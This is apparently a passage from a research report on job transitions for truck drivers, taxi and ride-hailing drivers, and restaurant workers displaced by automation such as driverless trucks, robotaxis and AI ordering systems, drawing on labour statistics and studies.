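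Delivery and forklift driving came next. They offer many more jobs but pay 18% less, a loss of almost AU$13,000 a year for a driver on the full-time median of AU$71,500. Train and crane work pays at least 36% more than trucking, but the researchers ranked it lower because there are few openings and train drivers need a formal qualification.

The researchers didn't publish the number of moves into each occupation, so the best check on these recommendations is the US data, which partly supports them. Bus and forklift drivers belong to the transport and material-moving group, which was the largest destination for both kinds of US trucker. Operating heavy machinery was one of the common jobs among truckers who moved into construction. Delivery driving can't be checked, because the US survey still counts a trucker who switches to a delivery van as a truck driver.

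But most US drivers who changed occupation took jobs that aren't on the Australian list. The 17 occupations on that list all belong to transport, construction and mining, production, or farming, fishing and forestry. Only 42% of for-hire leavers and 46% of private-carriage leavers in the US moved into those broad groups, so the share who entered one of the 17 occupations can't be higher than that. The rest went into management, office work, sales, repair, services and professional work.

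Australian and US truckers differ most clearly in how often they move into office work. Bratanova and colleagues described general clerical work as an underused option for Australian truckers, because it is relatively well paid and in demand but few of them enter it. In the United States, about one in seven truckers who left the occupation moved into office and administrative jobs. This may be partly because the US category includes dispatchers, who work alongside drivers. However, that category is also expected to lose more jobs than any other over the next decade.

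Wang and colleagues' short lists therefore leave out much of the work former drivers do. If the 11,000 long-haul drivers laid off in the worst year of Waschik and colleagues' model all followed the for-hire pattern, about 2,000 would move into other transport jobs, 1,500 into office jobs and 1,200 into construction. The record is a poorer guide to what would happen if hundreds of thousands of drivers left at once, because it contains no example of that.

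### Which alternatives appeal to drivers

Surveys and job searches give some evidence of what drivers would like to do. In *Identifying alternative occupations for truck drivers displaced due to autonomous vehicles*, Van Fossen, Chang and colleagues drew up lists of jobs from O*NET and asked 202 US long-distance drivers to rate six of them. The drivers were 44 on average and had driven trucks for about nine years. More than a third were owner-operators.

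The researchers searched O*NET in two ways. One search found 158 occupations that share at least six of truck driving's eight main skills. The other found 50 with similar tasks or in the same industry. Another 41 occupations appeared in both searches, and the researchers put these on a separate list. They picked two jobs from each list, one a close match to trucking and one a weaker match:

| List | Closer match | Weaker match |
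|---|---|---|
| Shared skills | Machine setter and operator | Electrical and electronics repairer |
| Shared work or industry | Cargo and freight agent | Retail loss prevention specialist |
| Both | Bus and truck mechanic | Excavating machine operator |

Drivers were more interested in the closer matches, which averaged 3.83 out of 5, than in the weaker ones, which averaged 3.60. They also preferred the jobs with similar work or in the same industry (3.84) to those that only shared skills (3.60), possibly because they knew more about the first group. This fits the US record, in which many for-hire drivers stayed in transport and warehousing.

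The differences are small, and drivers were fairly positive about all six jobs. But they were rating short descriptions that didn't mention pay, rather than choosing between real offers. Pay could easily change the order. The work-and-industry list had the lowest average pay of the three lists and included vehicle cleaners, who earned a median of $25,800.

The lists also show the limits of matching jobs by skill. Air traffic controller, with a median salary of $122,990, appeared in both searches. Van Fossen and colleagues recorded that it shares six skills with truck driving but needs 12 that truckers don't use.

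In August 2017, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, reported which jobs truckers clicked on when pay was visible. About half of their clicks were on jobs outside transportation. Compared with other job seekers, truckers were especially drawn to oil and gas work and to operating heavy machinery in construction and logging. They were almost 14 times as likely as other users to click on pile-driving jobs.

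That ratio measures truckers' interest in pile-driving jobs relative to that of all users, not how many truckers might become pile drivers. If one in 10,000 clicks by all users went to pile-driving jobs, only about one in 700 clicks by truckers would.

The ten occupations that interested truckers most paid an average of $45,233 a year, slightly more than the $43,590 that truckers earned. Indeed Hiring Lab doubted that most truckers would get those jobs, because there were few openings. It thought displaced truckers were more likely to earn about what other high-school graduates did, roughly $8,000 less than trucking paid. This estimate is crude because it ignores drivers' experience and the managers and supervisors among those who leave. Still, it suggests that drivers may end up in lower-paying jobs than the ones they want.

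### Exits in the freight downturn of 2022 to 2025

US trucking has recently lost many jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. Employment peaked at nearly 1,589,000 in October 2022 and then fell by about 122,000, according to revised figures in the trade magazine Land Line. The industry lost 41,000 of those jobs in 2024 and 28,000 in 2025. Earlier figures had put the total loss at 75,000.

Drivers make up most of the industry's payroll, but not all of it, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The payroll count therefore includes some workers who aren't drivers, although Land Line describes them all as drivers.

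The loss is close to 8% in a little over three years, or about 2.5% a year. At the usual turnover rate, ordinary departures would be about four times as large as the reduction, so it could have happened without layoffs, except where an employer closed.

The fleet-technology company Motive found that the number of drivers leaving their jobs fell steadily between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, Transport Topics reported, possibly because they had fewer jobs to choose from. The National Academies also say that turnover falls when there is less freight, because other carriers have fewer openings. Higher pay may also have encouraged drivers to stay. Their pay rose by more than 20% after inflation between 2019 and 2024, according to FleetOwner's *Not enough drivers or too many?*.

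However, these reports mainly describe drivers changing employers. In the previous slump, drivers seem to have left the occupation at a much steadier rate than they left employers. Burks and Monaco report that annual turnover at large truckload carriers averaged 94% between 1995 and 2017 but fell to 39% in early 2010. The share of for-hire drivers who changed occupation was 18% in 2007, 19% in 2009 and 17% in 2010.

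Those yearly figures each come from only about 400 drivers and leave out anyone without a job. Still, they are a reason to think a weak freight market would reduce attrition less than the fall in company turnover suggests.

Little information is available on where drivers went after 2022. In FreightWaves' *Riding trucking's waves*, the analyst Avery Vise said that most closures were at small carriers and that most displaced drivers had found work elsewhere in trucking. Vise gave no figures for this, and the job losses known at the time were later revised upward.

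Many drivers also seem to want another trucking job. In a spring 2026 survey described in Transport Topics' *Trucking Turnover Risk Rises With Freight Rebound*, 58.1% of respondents were looking for one, up from 46.8% a year earlier. During the downturn, drivers from failed carriers could apply to larger companies, whose fleets Vise said had grown. Driverless trucks could eliminate that option.

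## Where taxi and ride-hailing drivers can go

Researchers know much less about where taxi and ride-hailing drivers go when they stop driving than about where truckers go. Most of these drivers are self-employed, and many drive for only a few months or alongside another job. The best evidence of how they respond to a shock comes from the 2010s, when Uber brought a large number of new drivers into the taxi business.

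### What happened when Uber arrived

Uber started in San Francisco in May 2010 and reached nearly every large US city within a few years. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, used the staggered launch dates to estimate its effect on taxi drivers in the 50 largest metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2015. Their data came from an annual government survey of one in every 100 Americans. They fitted an equation of this form:

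log(taxi drivers' hours or hourly earnings) = city effect + year effect + δ × (1 if Uber operates in the city, otherwise 0) + effects of other city characteristics + error

The city effect removes permanent differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. δ is the extra change that remains in cities that had Uber. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

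| Taxi drivers | Change in total hours worked | Change in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All | +8% (−6% to +24%) | −7% (−14% to +1%) |
| Employed | +4% (−11% to +23%) | −10% (−17% to −1%) |
| Self-employed, including Uber drivers | +42% (−11% to +128%) | +10% (−12% to +38%) |

Employment doesn't appear to have fallen, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of work for employed drivers. Only the fall in their hourly earnings is statistically reliable. When the equation allows each city its own long-term trend, the estimated fall is about 8%, and even that result becomes uncertain. The published version, *Drivers of disruption?* (2018), puts the earnings loss at about 10% and again finds no significant effect on how much taxi drivers worked.

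Drivers seem to have kept working similar hours with fewer passengers. In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell by 65% between 2012 and 2014.

However, employed drivers were a small part of the trade. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2010 the US taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 employed drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones. The survey also doesn't distinguish a cab driver of 20 years from someone who joined Uber last month, since both are self-employed drivers. Abraham and colleagues therefore used tax records to follow people who were driving before ride-hailing arrived.

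One study found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the industry after Uber entered their city, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in cities that did. Relatively few established drivers moved into employee jobs because of ride-hailing. Taxi drivers who lost fares to Uber were therefore more likely to accept lower earnings than to find an employer, which gives little reason to expect them to switch quickly now.

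### Why robotaxis are a different kind of shock

Uber made taxi rides easier to book and often cheaper, so people took more rides and more drivers were needed. The number of self-employed drivers in the industry more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, according to Abraham and colleagues. Cab drivers who were losing passengers to Uber could sign up to drive for it.

Neither of these things helps when the new competitor has no driver. Robotaxis may also increase the number of rides people take, but drivers benefit only from the rides that robotaxis don't serve:

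Human-driven rides = total rides × (1 − robotaxis' share)

If robotaxis take 20% of rides, the total number of rides has to grow by 25% to leave drivers with as much work as before. If robotaxis take half, the total has to double. Enough growth is possible at first, because cheap robotaxis could attract people who now drive themselves, and some of those people might occasionally call a human driver. Sustaining enough growth becomes much harder as the robotaxis' share rises, unless governments require a human operator on board.

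### How many robotaxis are on the road

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service. It was open to the public in 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it operated in 15 metropolitan areas with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of them are in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

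*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. At two trips an hour, a driver working 40 hours a week would complete 80 rides, so Waymo was doing the work of roughly 4,500 full-time drivers. It had a little over 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car completed about as many rides as two full-time drivers.

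At that rate, 20,000 cars would do the work of about 40,000 full-time drivers, a fifth of the taxi and ride-hailing jobs in official US statistics. That forecast is probably too high for 2027, because some of the new cars will go abroad and the fleet may be growing faster than demand. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second.

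The official job count is also a poor measure of how many people drive. Abraham and colleagues' tax data imply that about a million Americans had at least $1,000 in fares in 2019, though most of them probably drove for only part of the year. If automation took over rides equal to 40,000 full-time jobs, it would therefore affect far more than 40,000 people, though many would lose only a little income.

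In China, the technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service called Apollo Go. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an account of Baidu's results, that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Lin, Dong and Tang (2025) found in *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility* that Apollo Go's biggest driverless operation, in Wuhan, covered a larger area than Waymo's in San Francisco.

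Robotaxi growth in China has been less steady than it appears from these figures. On 31 March 2026, a system failure left many Apollo Go cars stranded on Wuhan's roads, and Baidu suspended service across the city the next day. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July. In August, Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A driver in Wuhan could therefore have lost customers to robotaxis in 2025 and faced no competition from them in April 2026.

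### What has happened to drivers' pay

Most of the US evidence comes from Gridwise, a company that collects data from ride-hailing drivers. It has published several comparisons between robotaxi cities and the whole country, but they use different measures and periods.

| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
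| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Hourly pay before expenses | Los Angeles −3.7%, San Francisco −1.7%, Phoenix −0.4% | +1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Platform's fee as a share of the fare | −17.6% | +6.9% |

The July figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and the fourth-quarter figures from the same website's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Both suggest that robotaxis are taking passengers from human drivers. But robotaxis alone can't easily explain why pay fell more in Austin than in Phoenix, since Austin had only about 100 Waymo cars then. The share of time that drivers spent with passengers also rose slightly in both cities. Several experienced Austin drivers said their earnings had dropped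 by 30% to 40%, far more than the city average. They may have been unlucky or worked mainly in the neighbourhoods Waymo served.

However, the 2026 figures in Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* show that drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16% in San Francisco, which has Waymo's largest fleet. Over two years, the typical platform fee there fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64, while the median price riders paid stayed at $16.95. Uber and Lyft may have given up part of their own income to compete with Waymo without cutting drivers' pay. Some drivers may also have quit and left more rides for the others, which would raise average pay even if robotaxis had reduced the total amount of work. Quarterly earnings can also rise because people drive for longer. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market changes.

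Lower platform fees may be protecting drivers, but they can't do so for much longer, because platforms in San Francisco have only $1.64 a trip left to give up. According to S&P Global projections that Gridwise cites, large robotaxi services would probably have to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable, while rides with human drivers cost about $3.25 a mile. At those rates, a trip of 4.25 miles, Waymo's recent average in California, would cost $4.25 by robotaxi and $13.81 with a human driver. Even eliminating the platform's fee wouldn't close that gap, so drivers would have to accept far less per trip or concentrate on rides that robotaxis don't offer.

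Robotaxis may also attract some of drivers' best customers first. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, found that 268 early Waymo users in three markets had previously taken 72% more Uber trips than people who never used Waymo. Customers who switch later may be less valuable to drivers.

In cities such as Austin and Atlanta, where Uber offers rides with both robotaxis and human drivers, a driver's income also depends on how Uber divides trips between them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Castro, Gao and Martin in which a poorly managed transition to robotaxis lowers drivers' income and can make the service worse for riders.

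#### The estimate from Wuhan

The most direct academic estimate comes from Wuhan. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily income records for taxi drivers and compared how drivers' incomes changed after the robotaxi service Apollo Go launched. They estimated that robotaxis reduced drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. In a separate survey, drivers said robotaxis had led them to work longer hours and look for other jobs. If their hours did increase, their hourly income fell by more than 10.9%.

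That is close to the loss that Uber caused employed US taxi drivers, but it is surprisingly large for the number of robotaxis. The South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* described the fleet in 2024 as tiny next to the city's 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. The robotaxis may have been concentrated where the affected drivers usually worked, or the drivers may also have been losing income to a growing number of human competitors. The 2026 suspension is a good test, because taxi drivers' income should have recovered that spring if robotaxis were the main cause.

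### A fallback for people who lose other jobs

Ride-hailing displaces workers, but it also gives work to people who have lost jobs elsewhere. Those with a suitable car can often start driving within days, without persuading an employer to hire them.

Abraham and colleagues measured how often displaced workers become drivers. They identified people who had left an employer that cut at least 50 jobs and 30% of its workforce in a single quarter, then checked whether those people reported income from driving the next year. Few did before Uber came to their city. After Uber arrived, the chance of a displaced worker becoming a driver rose substantially, and it kept rising with each year that Uber operated there. Displaced workers became only slightly more likely to enter other kinds of self-employment, so the increase in driving was not just part of a general move towards self-employment.

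*An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2015) likewise suggested that Uber might serve as a bridge for people looking for other work. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers in which 74% said they drove partly to keep a steady income because their other sources of income were unpredictable.

Chinese drivers use ride-hailing in the same way. In *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*, Wu and Wang (2024) interviewed a 36-year-old in Wuhan who started driving part time when construction work slowed. He was one of about seven million ride-hailing drivers in the country.

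Income from driving is usually modest. The average person who started driving in the United States in 2016 took in $10,460 that year and reported $8,360 in expenses, which left $2,110. Drivers can deduct a generous flat rate for each mile, so many kept more cash than they reported as profit. Still, the money was more useful for covering a few months' rent than for replacing a salary.

Losing taxi and ride-hailing work as a fallback would hurt truckers as well as people who have never driven for a living. A laid-off cook who can't earn something from driving, for example, may have to accept a bad job offer instead of waiting for a better one.

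Driving is also least useful as a fallback when many people need it at once. Suppose 100 drivers each make 16 trips a day, for a total of 1,600. If robotaxis take a quarter of the trips, each driver is left with 12. If 20 displaced workers then join them, everyone gets 10. The established drivers have lost more than a third of their trips, and the newcomers get far fewer than they would have a few years earlier.

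### Which jobs could take drivers in

Many part-time drivers would most likely rely on a job they already have. Three-quarters of the people who started driving in 2016 also earned a wage that year, up from about half in 2013, according to Abraham and colleagues. Of those with both kinds of income, only 19% got a quarter or more of their earnings from driving. Uber's totals also suggest that driving is often a side income. The company paid about $20.8 billion to 8.8 million drivers worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, or an average of roughly $2,400 each.

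These drivers need to replace the income from driving, but they don't need a new occupation. Some can ask for more hours at their main job. Others were driving because that job offered too few hours, and they may have to find another second job that fits around its schedule.

Full-time drivers have a harder decision. Delivering meals or groceries through an app is the easiest change, because they can use the same car and choose their own hours. But anyone else can start just as easily, and if many former ride-hailing drivers did, each courier would get fewer orders. Driving a delivery van for an employer is more secure, but official projections show relatively few new jobs in that work.

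Shuttle and paratransit work is a closer match. Paratransit services carry people whose disabilities prevent them from using ordinary buses, and the driver often helps passengers to the door or secures a wheelchair. This help makes the job harder to automate than ordinary taxi driving. Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, the official category that includes much of this work, earn a median of $37,290 a year. Employers need about 31,000 of them annually, assuming the category's share of openings in its broader group matches its share of jobs. Those openings could absorb drivers who move over gradually, but not 40,000 full-time drivers in a single year on top of the usual applicants. There are more jobs driving full-size buses, but they require a commercial licence.

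Care work has far more vacancies at slightly lower pay, and drivers have some relevant experience from dealing with strangers and getting around a city. But they may not take these jobs. Hardly any US truckers who changed occupation went into healthcare, and most ride-hailing drivers, like most truckers, are men. Newer drivers may be more open to care work, since women made up 25% of those who started in 2016, up from 15% in 2013.

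A steady job in any of these fields could pay more than driving, especially after the cost of the car. In 2011, established self-employed taxi and limousine drivers reported average net earnings of only $12,290, though this includes part-timers. Drivers' main loss may be control over their time. In the 2014 survey, 85% of Uber drivers said they drove for the flexibility. A parent who works around school hours can't easily get that from a shuttle company.

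Many traditional taxi drivers have fewer options. About 69% of the people who entered the industry in 2013, before ride-hailing had spread widely, were born outside the United States. Some may have foreign qualifications that employers don't recognise or an immigration status that limits where they can work.

#### Jobs with the robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies need people to clean, charge and repair their cars, and remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. Former drivers could do some of this work with little training, but there won't be nearly enough of it to replace the lost driving jobs.

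Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff in California dealt with 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. If each stop took two minutes, that was about 5,400 hours of work, enough for ten full-time employees, and if each took ten minutes, enough for about 50. Waymo would need more people, perhaps a few hundred, to cover nights and busy periods. But the rides it completed that quarter would have needed about 3,900 full-time drivers. Remote staff can also work from another state or country, so these jobs may not be in the cities where drivers lose theirs.

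Depot jobs do have to be local. But each driverless car in California does the work of about two full-time drivers, so a depot would need two full-time workers per car to replace all the lost work. Employing that many people would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver. If depots hypothetically employed one worker for every ten cars, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would create 2,000 jobs, while the cars could do the work of about 40,000 full-time drivers.

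This work may also grow more slowly than the fleet, because better software would probably reduce the remote help needed per mile, and companies could automate some of the charging and cleaning. So far, remote help has risen with the distance driven. Hubbard found that it stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters.

### Drivers who owe money on a car or a medallion

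A driver in debt may keep driving long after it stops being worthwhile. Suppose someone owes $20,000 on a car now worth $14,000 and pays $450 a month. Selling the car would leave them with a $6,000 debt and no vehicle for commuting or delivery work. If robotaxis cut their income, working longer hours may look like the only way to meet the payments. Delivery apps are attractive because the driver can keep using the car to earn money, whereas a shuttle job provides a vehicle but the driver must still make payments on their own.

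Owners of taxi medallions, the transferable permits that some cities use to limit the number of cabs, can have large debts. In New York, medallions sold for over $1 million at their peak in 2014, then lost most of their value as Uber and Lyft grew. Many owner-drivers had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy one. They couldn't leave the trade without defaulting or selling at a huge loss until a 2021 agreement, backed by the city, reduced many of the loans to $170,000.

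Annual earnings figures don't include this kind of loss. Abraham and colleagues found that drivers' earnings held up better in cities that limited taxi numbers. But a driver there could earn almost as much as before while the medallion meant to pay for retirement became nearly worthless. Robotaxis could reduce the value of the remaining medallions further. An owner who still has a large loan may not be able to live on a shuttle driver's wage and keep up the payments, even if a company is eager to hire.

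## Where food-service workers go when restaurants need fewer of them

Restaurant workers change jobs so often that restaurants could cut many positions with few layoffs. Nearly half of those who change employers go to another restaurant. The rest go to shops, temp agencies, hotels, care homes and many other workplaces. If machines reduce the need for staff, the people most affected may be those who would otherwise have been hired, such as teenagers, recent migrants and people who have lost work elsewhere.

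### What restaurants are automating

Most restaurant automation so far has been in taking orders, with kiosks at the counter and now voice systems at drive-throughs. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's uses a voice system to take 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), and the orders that need help from staff have fallen by half since January. Taco Bell uses voice ordering at more than 890 drive-throughs.

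If a worker would have spent two minutes on each Checkers & Rally's order, the system saves about 37,000 hours a month, equal to the work of about 340 people at 25 hours a week. But those hours are saved two minutes at a time in restaurants across the chain. The worker wearing the headset may also take payments or pour drinks, so a restaurant could serve customers faster instead of scheduling fewer workers.

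PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that staff quit less when they no longer have to take every order over a headset. That is good for the workers, though it would mean the company could cut fewer jobs through attrition. AI ordering may not explain the whole decline, because quitting has fallen across the industry. An average of 5.8% of US hotel and restaurant staff quit each month in 2022, compared with 4.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

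Cooking has proved harder to automate. AI-guided robot arms can now fill meal trays, but PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) describes them on factory production lines, not in restaurant kitchens. Factories could still take some work from kitchens if restaurants buy more ready-made food. In some cities, small robots deliver meals along the pavement. They mostly compete with couriers, many of whom are self-employed, so any work they take over won't show up in restaurant payrolls. They could also leave less work for ride-hailing drivers who hope to switch to food delivery.

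### Whether restaurant employment has fallen

US restaurants and bars added 59,000 jobs in August 2026, about five times their average monthly gain over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That brought them to 12.4 million jobs. Employment fell in each of the next three months. The National Restaurant Association's *Total restaurant industry jobs* (2026) reports a loss of 21,600 jobs in November and a net loss of 45,000 over six months, including August's gain.

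A loss of 45,000 jobs is about 0.4% of the restaurant workforce. Restaurants lost more than that in the first two months of 2025 and later recovered. In November 2026 they still had 55,000 more jobs than in February 2020, just before the pandemic.

The pattern of job losses since 2020 doesn't point to automation as the main cause. Full-service restaurants, where waiting staff still usually take orders, had 164,000 (3%) fewer jobs in October 2026 than before the pandemic. Quick-service and fast-casual restaurants, which have the most use for kiosks and voice ordering, had 67,000 more. Coffee, doughnut and ice cream shops had 222,000 (28%) more. By state, employment is 20% above its 2019 level in South Dakota and nearly 6% below it in Vermont, although chains can install the same kiosks in both.

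Fast-food employment might have grown faster without ordering technology, and recent figures are consistent with that. Full-service restaurants added 60,000 jobs in the past year, while the limited-service segments combined added 42,000. The technology could be holding back hiring at limited-service restaurants, or full-service restaurants could be recovering late.

The association thinks restaurants are deliberately cutting staff while also struggling to hire. It reports that hospitality has fewer job openings, but that more owners have vacancies they find hard to fill, and many of those owners blame a shrinking labour pool. The overall US job market is weak too. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

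### How many people leave, and where they go

US hotels and restaurants had 9.3 million departures and 9.4 million hires in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. About 7.2 million of the departures were resignations and 1.9 million were layoffs or dismissals. Departures equalled 65% of the industry's roughly 14.3 million jobs, a count from the bureau's *All Employees, Accommodation and Food Services* (2026).

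That rate includes moves between restaurants, and one person can leave several employers in a year, so it is far higher than the share of workers who leave food-service occupations, which is about 20%.

For a single restaurant, the higher rate matters. At 65%, an outlet with 20 staff loses 13 in a year, so if new kiosks mean it needs two fewer people, it hires 11 replacements instead of 13. But if every restaurant cuts jobs at once, moves between restaurants no longer help, because workers who leave one apply to another. The industry's workforce then shrinks only as people leave the industry. Even so, restaurants as a whole could cut more than a tenth of their jobs in a year before the cuts exceeded departures, although some outlets would still have to lay people off.

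The U.S. Census Bureau's *Job-to-Job Flow Linkages for 3-digit NAICS Subsectors by Year* shows where restaurant and bar workers went when they changed employers:

| New employer's industry | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another restaurant or bar | 44.9% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Administrative and support services | 8.4% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| General merchandise shops | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
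| Food and drink shops | 3.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Hotels | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Amusement, gambling and recreation | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Nursing and residential care | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Petrol stations and fuel dealers | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Clinics and other outpatient or home healthcare | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
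| All other industries | 27.8% | 30.7% | 29.1% | 29.5% |

About 15% of those who left the industry in 2019 went to administrative and support firms, and another 15% went to the three kinds of shop in the table. Between 6% and 7% went into residential care or outpatient and home healthcare. That share is small, but fewer than 2% of truckers who changed occupation went into healthcare of any kind. Care employers expect to need many workers, and restaurant workers seem more willing than drivers to take those jobs.

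Warehousing isn't among the ten largest destinations, so no more than 1.7% of job changers went there in 2019. The true share is probably higher, because administrative and support services include temp agencies, and a cook who joins an agency may end up packing boxes in a warehouse. Office work is even harder to count because the figures record the employer's industry, not the person's job. A former waiter who now works at a hospital could be a receptionist or serve lunch in the canteen.

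The data cover only people who moved from one employer to another with little or no break. They leave out people who went back to education, stopped work to look after children, became unemployed, or became self-employed.

Restaurants lose more workers to other industries than they gain from them. Between 2010 and 2022, an average of 156 people left restaurants for a job in another industry for every 100 who moved the other way. For nursing and residential care alone, the ratio was 168 to 100. Yet restaurant employment grew for most of that period, so restaurants must have hired large numbers of people who weren't working, including many starting their first job.

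### The pandemic as a test

Full-service restaurants alone lost nearly 3.7 million jobs in the first two months of the pandemic. This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when restaurants suddenly need far fewer workers, and some of the results are encouraging.

Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Re-employment, Recall, and Industry Transitions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed Californians who claimed unemployment benefits. They compared people who lost their jobs in spring 2020 with people who had lost them in late 2018, when the economy was strong. A year later, every 100 claimants from hotels and restaurants had ended up as follows:

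| Situation a year later | Claimed in late 2018 | Claimed in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Back with the old employer | 23 | 31 |
| Working for a different employer | 48 | 29 |
| Not on a California payroll | 29 | 40 |

The first row, workers who returned to their old employer, is the least relevant to automation, because a restaurant that has replaced someone with a machine won't usually call them back. Excluding those workers, about 62% of the 2018 group had found work, compared with 42% of the 2020 group. The comparison is rough, because workers who weren't called back may differ from the rest, but it suggests that laid-off restaurant workers are much more likely to find work when other employers are hiring.

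Even in 2021, 65% of the 2020 claimants who had a job were back in hotels or restaurants. The others most often went into retail. Only about 21 of every 100 claimants had therefore found work in another industry within a year.

#### The workers who did not return

By 2021, many restaurants had reopened but could not find enough staff. Berger-Gross (2022), in *What Happened to North Carolina's Restaurant Workers After the COVID-19 Recession?*, estimated that North Carolina had 39,000 fewer restaurant workers than it would have had if the industry had kept growing at its earlier pace. To explain the gap, he compared people's moves into and out of restaurant work between 2019 and 2021 with those between 2017 and 2019.

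An increase in workers leaving for other industries accounted for 47% of the shortfall, or about 18,000 workers. An increase in workers leaving the workforce accounted for another 32%, or about 12,500. Most of the rest came from fewer people moving in from other industries, and only 3% came from fewer people taking restaurant jobs as they entered the workforce.

The workers who left went mostly to the same industries as before the pandemic, but in greater numbers. For example, 14,000 moved to general merchandise stores, up from 10,000 before. All the main destinations paid more than restaurants. A typical restaurant job in North Carolina paid $22,000 in 2021, compared with $24,000 in food shops and $31,000 in administrative and support services. Median pay in professional and technical firms was almost three times as high as in restaurants.

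Those medians cover everyone in the industry, so they don't show what a former cook earned there. Someone who joins an accounting firm as a cleaner or receptionist won't earn an accountant's salary. The smaller differences, such as the $2,000 between restaurants and food shops, are probably a better guide to what most leavers gained.

U.S. Census Bureau figures show that the share of job changers going to retail rose the most, while the share going to professional and technical firms hardly changed and the share going to administrative and support firms fell. Press reports were rosier. Anchorage Daily News' *Restaurants can't find workers because they've found better jobs* (2023) described laid-off hospitality workers moving into office jobs with more flexibility and often better pay. Some certainly did, and the move may have been more common among people who took a long break before their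 next job, since the job-to-job data leave them out.

The shift also depended partly on policy. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Shift away from service jobs seen* reports that it was strongest in the United States, and that many European countries had subsidised employers to keep people in their jobs. In Canada, a quarter of a million former hotel and restaurant workers had found work in another industry by February 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives.

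#### Why automation would be different

Many of these workers moved up because other employers badly needed people. Berger-Gross reported that 2021 had the fewest jobseekers per opening on record. Restaurants tried to get their workers back and could not. If restaurants automated instead, workers would have less choice about when to leave or which jobs to accept. This difference helps explain why North Carolina's leavers moved to better-paying industries, while Rose and Shem-Tov found that losing a low-wage job usually reduces earnings for years.

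Most of the likely destinations also hire far fewer people now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts of annual hires show how much has changed:

| Industry | Hires in 2021 | Hires in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 12.4 million | 9.4 million | −24% |
| Retail | 10.2 million | 6.9 million | −32% |
| Professional and business services | 15.1 million | 12.3 million | −19% |
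| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 3.9 million | 3.3 million | −13% |
| Healthcare and social assistance | 8.1 million | 8.7 million | +7% |

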